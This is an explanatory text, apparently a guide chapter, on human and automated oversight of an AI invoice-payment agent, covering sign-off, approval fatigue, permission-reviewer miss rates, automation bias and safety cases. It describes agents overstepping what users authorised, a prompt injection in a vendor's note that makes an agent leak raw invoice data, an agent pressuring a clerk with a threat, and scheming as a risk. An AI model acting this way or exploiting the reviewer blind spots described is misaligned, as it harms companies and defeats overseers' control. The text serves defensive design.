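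Each week, the clerk could ask buyers about the eight small payments that the judge rates most suspicious, in addition to the random 5%. This would raise the cost of the audits from €30 to about €62, plus €7.50 for the model. The random audits have to continue at the same rate because they work equally well on invoices that the judge rates as convincing.

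## Human sign-off before an action

*Sign-off* is a person's recorded approval of a specific action before it runs. A second model can list the differences between an order and an invoice, but the finance manager still decides whether a payment above €10,000 goes out, and a clerk decides whether to change a supplier's account number. Sign-off protects the company only if the person has good evidence and enough attention left to read it, and if the action that runs is the one they approved.

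### What an approval adds

People know things that no record contains. The manager may remember that the company cancelled a building project last week, so a €30,000 invoice for roof beams looks wrong to her even though it matches an order and a delivery.

Her knowledge is much less useful if the screen shows only the agent's sentence "Matches order and delivery" above two buttons. She may not learn that the invoice is for roof beams, and her approval just repeats the agent's statement under a more senior name. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), human oversight helps only when people can see for themselves what the agent is doing.

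A simple ratio measures how much an approval is worth. Let b be the share of bad requests that a reviewer approves and g the share of good ones. Then

odds that an approved request is bad = odds before the review × b/g

If the reviewer approves the same share of bad requests (b) as of good ones (g), b/g is 1 and an approved request is no more likely to be good than any other. Suppose 1 in 100 requests is bad, and the reviewer approves half of the bad requests and 95% of the good ones. Then about 1 in 190 approved requests is bad. Refusing everything would reduce b to zero, but it would also stop the company's business, so a test of sign-off has to measure both b and g.

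### Approval fatigue

People who answer many approval requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless.

To test how carefully people review permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. The command never ran, even if a tester approved it.

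Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

The testers also added very little to the automated reviewer. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers stopped 6. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

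Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It sells the agent, and it published the study in the same article that announced auto mode as the default for most subscribers. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no data or customers of their own to protect. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show the dangerous command, so the testers who saw it after 50 requests may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster. The article also doesn't include a false-alarm rate for the commands in this test.

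In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People may overstate their own care, so the true figures could be worse. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of misused file access. In 80 of these, the cause was automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information, with some reports involving both.

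### What automated permission review misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer for the agent's actions. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. For riskier actions, such as most shell commands, a model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it checks again, this time reasoning before it decides. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

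In Anthropic's tests of this design, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite other people's work. A reviewer for the invoice agent could make the same mistake by reading "sort out this supplier's account" as permission to change the supplier's bank details.

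*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), an outside study, found much higher miss rates for actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The reviewer built into OpenAI's Codex missed 92% of 84 such actions, and the one in Qwen Code missed 80% of 35. The figures for Claude Code range from 10 to 16 misses in 24. These actions were probably harder to recognise than Anthropic's clearly dangerous commands. When the researchers explicitly stated what the user had authorised, the miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%. The samples are small, but the result is a good reason to write down an agent's limits, so that the reviewer has less to guess.

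In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Even after a study in which people did so badly, this advice makes sense if a person reviewing one important change works differently from a person clicking through their fiftieth request.

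### When more requests reduce safety

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when a tired reviewer gets more requests. The model contains no human data. Its reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a capacity of C requests, then gets steadily worse. After n requests, the chance of a catch is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

An AI guard scores 125 coding actions for risk, sends those above a threshold to a reviewer, and lets the others run automatically. If the threshold is high, the guard lets dangerous actions through, but if it is low, the reviewer gets so many requests that they tire and approve dangerous actions. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th request and one in five from the 65th onwards.

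| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, sending the reviewer more actions makes the system less safe past a certain point. Turan states that this follows directly from the assumed fatigue, so the result doesn't show how quickly real people tire. An unusually high share of the actions, 83 of 125, were also dangerous by the study's definition. In ordinary work, harmless requests would use up much more of the reviewer's attention.

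Anthropic's testers also got worse with time, but even at the start they stopped only about 17% of dangerous actions. If that is typical, sending people fewer requests would by itself raise the share they stop from 5% to 17%. To do much better, the company also has to change what reviewers see and do.

### What the reviewer sees

A request can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and is allowed to send the external auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the filename are all acceptable, so nothing in the request shows that the file breaks the user's rule.

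The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The first, plain screen briefly described the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but brought them together, showing the user's restriction in the user's own words, the exact action, and the attachment's source, raw invoice rows, with links to the recorded events. A monitor supplied this evidence without using the agent's account of its work.

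| Screen | Unsafe requests approved (b) | Legitimate requests approved (g) | b/g | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.48 | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.37 | 38.6 s |
| Assembled evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28 | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The assembled screen did better than the log by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the log may be just as good. The assembled screen also didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen.

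For the invoice company, these figures are probably too optimistic, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe. People who rarely see a bad request have less reason to keep looking for one. The better screens also doubled the time per decision, which is practical only if the company asks reviewers for few decisions.

### Rules that hand the decision back

Companies can reduce approval requests by letting people set rules in advance, but this works only if the rules determine whether an action is allowed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

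One group of participants approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Group | Participants | Average requests per person | Overreach stopped |
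|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model decides what to send to the person | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, and 14.5 points less than the group with the model. Only the 20.1-point difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

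The rules did badly because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They had individually approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Participants in this group felt about as much in control as those in the other groups.

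Yan's result shows that "ask a person" isn't always a safe choice for cases a designer finds difficult. It doesn't count against the invoice company's fixed rules, such as the ban on letting the agent edit supplier records, because those rules leave nothing to decide later.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the overreach in Yan's study, but only 13.6% of the dangerous commands were stopped in Anthropic's. The number of requests explains only a small part of this gap. Yan's participants answered 18 requests and some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50, but even early in a session Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

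The kind of action probably matters more. Yan described each action in plain language, such as "Post publicly that the user is traveling", while Anthropic's testers had to judge a computer command. But some of what Yan counted as overreach was a matter of taste. When the assistant wanted to call the airport to confirm a flight, 30 of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action allowed it. Leaving out that call, the group stopped 68% of the overreaching actions.

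The participants also had different tasks. Anthropic's testers were writing software, and each request interrupted them. Yan's participants only had to supervise the assistant, and they had just answered eight questions about which actions they would allow. The assistant overreached in 7 of their 18 requests, which gave them a reason to stay alert, whereas each tester saw only one planted command. An accounts clerk who has other work to do and sees few bad requests is more like the testers.

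Nobody in either study could lose real money or data, so the stakes don't explain the difference. The clerk might be more careful with her employer's money, but neither study tested that.

The studies' findings on automated review conflict less than their headline results suggest. In Yan's study, the model flagged all seven overreach actions but could only refer them to participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also 3 of the 11 necessary actions. The 14.5-point difference is therefore between two ways of asking people, and doesn't measure how well a model blocks actions by itself.

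### Where to ask and what to bind

The company should rarely ask for sign-off. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules block some actions and allow others, and a person decides the rest. Suppose the manager decides on 15 payments above €10,000 and six requests to change bank details in a typical week, or 21 decisions in total. If she also approved the other 835 payments of €500 or more, at 33 seconds each, she would spend almost eight hours a week on them and get tired. The warehouse scan is better evidence for those payments.

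**Plans and irreversible actions.** Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of single requests, according to Anthropic. People engage more with plans, though they may reject many of them over taste rather than danger. A plan is also only a statement of intent, so if the manager approves "pay this week's large invoices", the payment service has to limit the agent to a specific list of payments, for example by turning her approval into a signed grant for them.

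*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that agents typically work from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the result, which is too late for a payment. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together. On 112 routine tasks, users had to make fewer decisions than with the usual approval requests, and the success rate was the same, at 99%. The payment service could hold each day's large payments until the afternoon and show them to the manager in one list. It should build the list from its own records, so that the agent can't leave out a payment.

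Even a command that matches the user's request can do something unexpected. In one test in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked an agent to run a deployment tool, which also overwrote the project's source code. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. The paper's system first ran it in a sandbox and gave an AI approver a short report of what had changed, and the approver blocked the command based on that report. The reports had a median size of 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw records, so a person could also read one. For a payment, the service can calculate the effect directly and show how much money will go to which account.

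An approval should cover only the exact action the manager saw. If the manager approves €12,000 for the steel supplier, the agent must not be able to use that approval for €21,000 or for another account. European Union rules on electronic payments address this with *dynamic linking*. The payer sees the amount and the payee, and the bank's authentication code is valid only for that amount and payee. The invoice company's payment service can do the same by storing a digital fingerprint of everything on the manager's screen and comparing it with the payment just before release. Each approval should work once and expire the same day.

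For a batch of payments, the European rules tie the code only to the total and the payees, so an agent could move €5,000 from one supplier's payment to another's without changing the total or the payees. The company should therefore include every line of a list in the fingerprint.

The most serious actions should need approval from two people, but the second approval is worth much less if both click through the same screen. If each person stops 13.6% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they stop about 25%. Better evidence helps more. Two reviewers who each approve 24.2% of unsafe requests would both approve about 6% if their mistakes were unrelated, but about 15% if the mistakes had a correlation of 0.5. To keep the correlation low, each reviewer should do a separate check and record a decision before seeing the other's. Otherwise, the second reviewer may approve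 because the first did, and the first may be less careful because someone else will look next.

The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built distinguishes a violation from a case in which it lacks the records to decide. When used as an automatic gate, it blocks both. In tests with two small, older models, it reduced the number of attacked runs that caused an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 each. Four fewer legitimate runs finished with each model. The loss was much larger when some records were missing, with only 76.7% of legitimate runs finishing.

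Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unclear cases to a person, with a note on what evidence is missing. That works if the person can find it. If the warehouse system is down, the manager can ask someone to look for the pallet, and the payment should wait until she has an answer. An "approve anyway" button would let an agent gain from any gap in the records.

### A new screen for bank details

The clerk already has to phone the supplier before changing its account number, but a poorly designed screen can undermine that call. If the screen shows the account number the agent took from an email and a phone number from the same email, a busy clerk may phone the fraudster and read out the last digits of the new account for them to confirm.

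| Part of the screen | Poor version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line | "Supplier has new bank details. The finance manager agrees." | The supplier's name and current account, from the supplier records |
| Origin of the request | Not shown | The original email from the mail server, or "No email found" |
| Phone number | The one in the email | The one on file, with the date of its last change |
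| New account number | The agent's number, already in the field | An empty field for the number the supplier reads out |
| Effect | Not shown | "€10,000 due on Friday will go to the new account" |
| Agent's explanation | At the top | Not shown |
| If the clerk does nothing | The software repeats the request every hour | The request expires after five working days and the old account stays |

The clerk handles a request as follows:

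1. She phones the supplier on the number on file. If anyone changed that number in the past 90 days, the screen shows the one from the last signed contract instead.
2. She asks whether the supplier wants to change its account and, if so, has the supplier read out the new number. The field stays locked until the company's phone system has logged a call to the supplier.
3. She types in the number, and a program compares it with the one in the agent's request. If they differ, she asks the supplier to repeat it. If they still differ, the program uses the supplier's number and records an error by the agent.
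4. She approves the change. Her approval covers this supplier, the old number and the new number, and the database accepts it once.
5. If the company pays the supplier more than €20,000 a week, the finance manager phones a different contact there and enters the number without seeing the clerk's entry. The database makes the change only if the two numbers match.

If a fraudster sent the email, the supplier tells the clerk it never asked for a change. If the agent swapped two digits, the comparison exposes the error. If the agent wrote that deliveries will stop at noon, the clerk never sees the threat. When she can't confirm a genuine request in time, the payment may be late, but it won't go to a stranger.

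Six requests a week take half an hour at five minutes per call. The manager's extra calls take a little longer, but a false change would cost €80,000 if the supplier is due €20,000 a week and complains after four weeks.

A clerk who has made 200 calls without finding a fraud may stop expecting one. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that operators become less prepared to step in as a system does more by itself. They recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. The phone call also makes the clerk's work less dependent on suspicion, because she has to ask the supplier for the new account number, and a supplier that hasn't changed banks won't have one.

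## Decisions people make on the strength of what the agent reports

A program can hold a payment until someone approves it, but many decisions never pass through a program. The finance manager also reads the invoice agent's Friday report, which might include the line "The packaging supplier is unreliable and I recommend ending the contract." If she believes it, she writes the termination letter herself. An engineering manager may likewise ship a product because an agent reported that the tests passed, and a doctor, a police officer or a bank may act on an AI's answer about a person.

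The law and medicine have dealt with this problem for longer than companies that use agents. Nearly all of their experience is with other AI outputs, such as face matches, credit scores and chatbot answers. An agent can mislead people more, because it also gathers the documents, chooses which to attach and writes the explanation, so the precedents set a minimum standard. If a face match needs support from evidence outside the software, an agent's report does too, and someone other than the agent has to find that evidence.

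### Rules against relying on a machine alone

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by Blue Note Logic, an organisation may not act on an AI system's remote identification of someone from their face or other physical features until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The European Commission's examples of such systems include software that compares a CCTV picture with a database to find out who someone is, but not a face scanner that visitors step up to at a stadium gate.

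The two-person check has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty. The exception applies only if the check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date for this group of systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and the National Law Review.

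The article covers any action or decision based on the identification. Its confirmation requirement is looser, because it specifies who must check but not what evidence they need. Two officers who compare the same blurred picture with the same photograph could both be misled by the resemblance that caused the software's error.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. A bank might try to avoid the article by having an employee sign each refusal of credit.

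SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sends the score to lenders. In case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The court reasoned that companies could circumvent Article 22 of the GDPR if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*.

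The court therefore looked at what lenders do with the score, and having an employee involved didn't settle the matter. But it left open how much influence is too much, a question that a commentary on Mondaq raises. The rate of agreement alone isn't enough to decide this, because a lender that follows nearly every score may be careless, or the scores may be good. It helps to know what else the lender looked at, but Article 22 doesn't list the evidence that would count.

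Article 22 protects individuals, so a packaging company couldn't use it to challenge the manager's letter, but a self-employed customer might. If the agent rated such customers and a clerk refused credit after almost every low rating, the article might still cover the refusals, even though the clerk signed them.

### When a lead becomes the proof

Many US police departments have a rule that a face match is only an investigative lead. The case of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how the rule can fail. Software matched a still from a shop's security video with his old driving-licence photo, and the search report carried a notice that the result was a lead and not probable cause for arrest. A detective put the photo in a line-up for a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and in January 2020 the police arrested him for a theft he hadn't committed.

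The line-up looked like a second piece of evidence, but the software had selected the photo because it resembled the man in the video. Someone comparing the two was likely to see the same resemblance. The value of her choice depends on the ratio

P(she picks him | guilty) / P(she picks him | innocent, but selected as a lookalike)

Suppose a witness picks a guilty man 80% of the time. If she picks a randomly chosen innocent man 10% of the time, her choice multiplies the odds of guilt by 8. If she picks an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, it multiplies them by only about 1.3. These percentages are invented, but a delivery note is also weaker evidence when an agent chooses which one the manager sees.

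Detroit's settlement with Williams in June 2024 addresses this weakness. The police now need independent evidence to arrest someone after a face match, even if a line-up directly following the match also identifies him. A phone record placing the suspect at the shop would be much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on his face. The settlement also requires an audit of cases since 2017 in which the police used a face match to get an arrest warrant. Without the audit, the department would learn of violations mainly from people it had wrongly arrested.

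Courts have had a similar problem with invented citations. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. Searching a legal database would have provided a check independent of ChatGPT in a minute or two.

Judges have made the same mistake. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out nonexistent allegations, misstated case outcomes and made-up quotes, according to the R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. Catching a misstated outcome requires reading the case, not just checking that it exists. The litigants had a strong reason to do that. The packaging supplier would also have a strong reason to check the agent's report, but never sees it.

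### How professionals respond to wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. People may follow wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each physician diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six patients. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered suggestions. The difference was 14 percentage points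 after adjustment. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three patients, they lowered scores on the affected three by about 28 points.

NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians used the advice, although nobody required them to. The training didn't make them immune. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped.

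Sánchez also describes a small study in which ten breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors, so the figures don't predict performance in a clinic. But they suggest that the finance manager may be less likely to notice a bad supplier if the agent's report doesn't mention it.

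People can miss an error even when the evidence is right beside it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of the five answers were correct. The work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

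When the mark was too low, teachers who thought an AI had given it set their own marks 22% further from the fair one, after statistical adjustment. When the mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. The errors that remained under either label matter more than the label itself. On average, teachers' marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points away from a mark they could have worked out from the list.

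### Training and warnings

Training can help by changing what people ask an AI to do. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) studied 1,559 judges in Pakistan, some of whom received an AI assistant and training tailored to it. The training appeared to shift these judges' use of the assistant towards improving text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show whether trained judges catch more of them.

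General warnings work only some of the time. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. A note at the top of every agent report saying that it may contain errors is unlikely to do much better, because it doesn't help the manager decide which lines to doubt.

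A warning about a particular case seems more useful than a general one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case-specific signals together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light averaged ratings from three other AI models, which could share ChatGPT's errors, so a green light shouldn't replace checking the evidence.

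### Why the agent's answer should come second

Someone who reads the agent's conclusion before the evidence already has an explanation for what the evidence shows. If the agent has called a supplier unreliable, six late deliveries out of 40 may look like proof, though she might have thought the record acceptable without the report. *First Impressions* (2026), which studied AI summaries of customer reviews, found that the summaries influenced people most when read before the reviews, and often didn't change the opinions of people who had already read the reviews.

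In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Dong Yan (2026) tested whether it matters if people form their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. The experiment assigned 240 trainee teachers at one Chinese university to three groups. One group worked without AI, and the other two each received six sound and six misleading recommendations about classroom problems. Of these two, one recorded its own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the other saw the recommendation first.

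When the advice was misleading, those who judged first had 1.9 times the other group's odds of a correct final answer and 0.4 times its odds of fully copying the misleading answer. When the advice was sound, judging first did no statistically significant harm, but the result doesn't rule out a modest amount. The experiment can't separate the effect of order from the effect of having to write down an answer.

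*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a trial in which 70 physicians saw an AI's analysis either before or after making their own assessment. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that wasn't significant, though the first group did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. But the researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as high as the physicians. Seeing good advice early does little harm, but the company needs the manager to make an assessment before reading the agent's report because of the weeks when the advice is bad.

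A person's judgement can also influence an AI's supposedly independent one. In a sample of cases from the same trial, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them first, compared with 3% if it hadn't. The agent therefore shouldn't have access to the manager's first judgement, or its report may simply repeat it.

Hospitals sometimes have a second person read every mammogram, but that person doesn't always correct the first reader's errors. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports on four radiologists who acted as second readers and could see the marks left by the first reader, either a person or an AI. The first reading was wrong in 446 of 1,760 cases, and the second readers left 233 of those errors in place. All four saw the marks, so the study can't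 show how many errors they would have avoided otherwise.

The second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether a person or an AI had read first, and in 13.6% when they didn't. They were also more likely to overturn an AI's mistake than a person's, with the first reader's accuracy held constant. The company should therefore label the agent's text wherever it appears, including when an employee pastes it into a presentation.

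### A procedure for decisions without an approval step

These findings suggest a procedure for any decision serious enough to need a row in the reliance register:

1. **Name the evidence in advance.** For each decision, specify what must exist apart from the AI's output. Choose evidence that could contradict the output and doesn't share its likely errors. A second person's opinion of the same document is weak on both counts.
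2. **Collect it first where possible.** The person who decides reads the evidence and records a provisional judgement before opening the AI's output. Sometimes the output has to come first, as when a face match supplies the suspect's name. The investigator then needs evidence of another kind, such as the phone record.
3. **Record both judgements.** Keep the provisional judgement, the AI's output and the final decision, with the time of each. If the person changes her mind, she names the record that persuaded her.
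4. **Audit the decisions.** Someone else looks for decisions without outside evidence, and for right judgements that became wrong after the person saw the AI's output.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends the same three records for clinicians, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) shows what they can reveal. In 560 assessments of tissue samples, experts gave their own estimate before seeing an AI's. After seeing it, they moved their estimate across a key threshold 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Recording only the final answers would have hidden these changes. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

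*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory verification can use up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. The company should therefore require it for only a few decisions and let people record "can't tell yet" as a provisional judgement.

### The manager and the packaging supplier

The finance manager can ignore most of the Friday report, because the payment service and the reconciliation program already check the payments. She needs the procedure perhaps twice a month, when she might end a contract, withhold a disputed sum or accuse a supplier of overcharging.

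| Claim in the agent's report | Evidence the manager needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "Deliveries are often late" | Due dates and arrival dates for all 40 recent orders | A program that reads the purchasing system and the warehouse scans |
| "The delays stopped the packing line" | The times and causes of stoppages | The production manager's log |
| "The supplier refuses to discuss it" | The supplier's own account | A phone call to the number on file |
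| "Another supplier would be more reliable" | Results from a trial order | The warehouse |

The program sends her the delivery list on Thursday. It covers the ten suppliers with the most late deliveries, whether or not the agent has mentioned them, so that she doesn't overlook one the report leaves out. She sees that the packaging supplier missed 6 of 40 dates, each by one day, and records "keep, and ask for improvement". The agent's report then opens on her screen.

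On Friday she reads in the agent's report that the delays stopped the packing line twice. That would matter, and she couldn't have learned it from the delivery list. She asks the production manager, whose log shows one two-hour stoppage for lack of boxes and another caused by a broken motor. She changes her decision to a formal warning and cites the log. The agent's report was useful because it prompted her question, even though half the claim was wrong.

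The purchasing system can enforce the procedure by blocking a termination letter until the form contains a provisional judgement and cites a record that the agent neither wrote nor selected. A program can check whether the record exists and who created it, but not whether the manager read it or whether it supports her decision.

Every quarter, an internal auditor lists the ended contracts and withheld payments recorded in the purchasing system and the ledger, and looks for the evidence behind each one. She works from these records rather than the completed forms because a manager who relied only on the agent's report may never have filled one in. If the evidence is missing, the manager has to gather it and decide again while the supplier can still be won back.

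## Testing the boundary and arguing for it in a safety case

Before the finance director lets the agent pay suppliers next quarter, she has to decide whether the register, the rules and the checks are good enough together. A safety case sets out the reasons for thinking they are, so that she and an outsider can examine them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common three-part layout. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is an established fact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

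### A claims tree for the invoice agent

The claim at the top should name the use, the harm and the period:

> While the agent processes supplier invoices from 1 January to 31 March, with its current model, software and permissions, its false statements will not cost the company and its suppliers more than €100,000 before someone catches one and stops the agent.

This follows if the register is complete and, for each row, the company either confirms the statement before anyone relies on it or limits the exposure. Both conditions must also hold until 31 March.

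| Claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The register lists everyone who relies on the agent's statements | The agent's permissions, and a quarter's payments, notices and record changes traced back to whatever set them off | An action that traces back to a statement with no row |
| 2a. Where a row requires confirmation, there is no way around the check | The payment service's code, and the bank's list of logins that can send money | A second login that can pay without the check |
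| 2b. The agent can't produce, select or alter the evidence | Permission settings, and the origin of every value the check looks up | A check that takes the order number from the agent's message |
| 2c. The condition is strong enough for the statement | Trial records that are wrong in just one detail | A wrong record that passes |
| 3a. In the other rows, programs enforce the limits | Attempts to exceed each limit | A split payment that gets through |
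| 3b. Audits expose false payments in time | The log of random selections, and clerks' results on known false payments | A kind of invoice that clerks never recognise as false |
| 4. Claims 1 to 3 stay true until 31 March | The change log, the list of exceptions and repeated tests | A change that nobody tested |

The rest of the tree depends on the first claim, because no check covers a path that the register leaves out.

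The right-hand column lists *defeaters*, conditions or findings that weaken or invalidate a claim. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. After reviewing 46 papers, they propose a card for each defeater. The card records who found the defeater and how, which part of the system it affects, what people did about it, how much risk remains and what should prompt a reassessment. A new accounts manager could see why her predecessor dismissed an objection. The authors have tried the cards in two case studies, but not yet with a wider group of users.

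The company's card for claim 3b would record a remaining risk that losses pass €100,000 before an audit exposes a false payment. The chance of this is about 0.75% if the agent makes false payments as fast as the caps allow and clerks recognise 80% of those they audit. The director has to accept that risk or pay for faster or more frequent audits.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) develops a larger tree for RobotCorp, an invented company that wants a coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. The tree's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million. The tree allots half of this risk to harm that involves human malice and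 splits the other half equally between mistakes and *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals the company didn't intend. The shares add up only if every possible harm belongs to exactly one branch.

The paper lists the fact that nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 figure as an open defeater, and it doesn't yet have the evidence for the new controls. The invoice company shouldn't copy such a number. It can calculate the 0.75%, but it has no basis for calculating the chance that its register is incomplete.

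### Planting false statements

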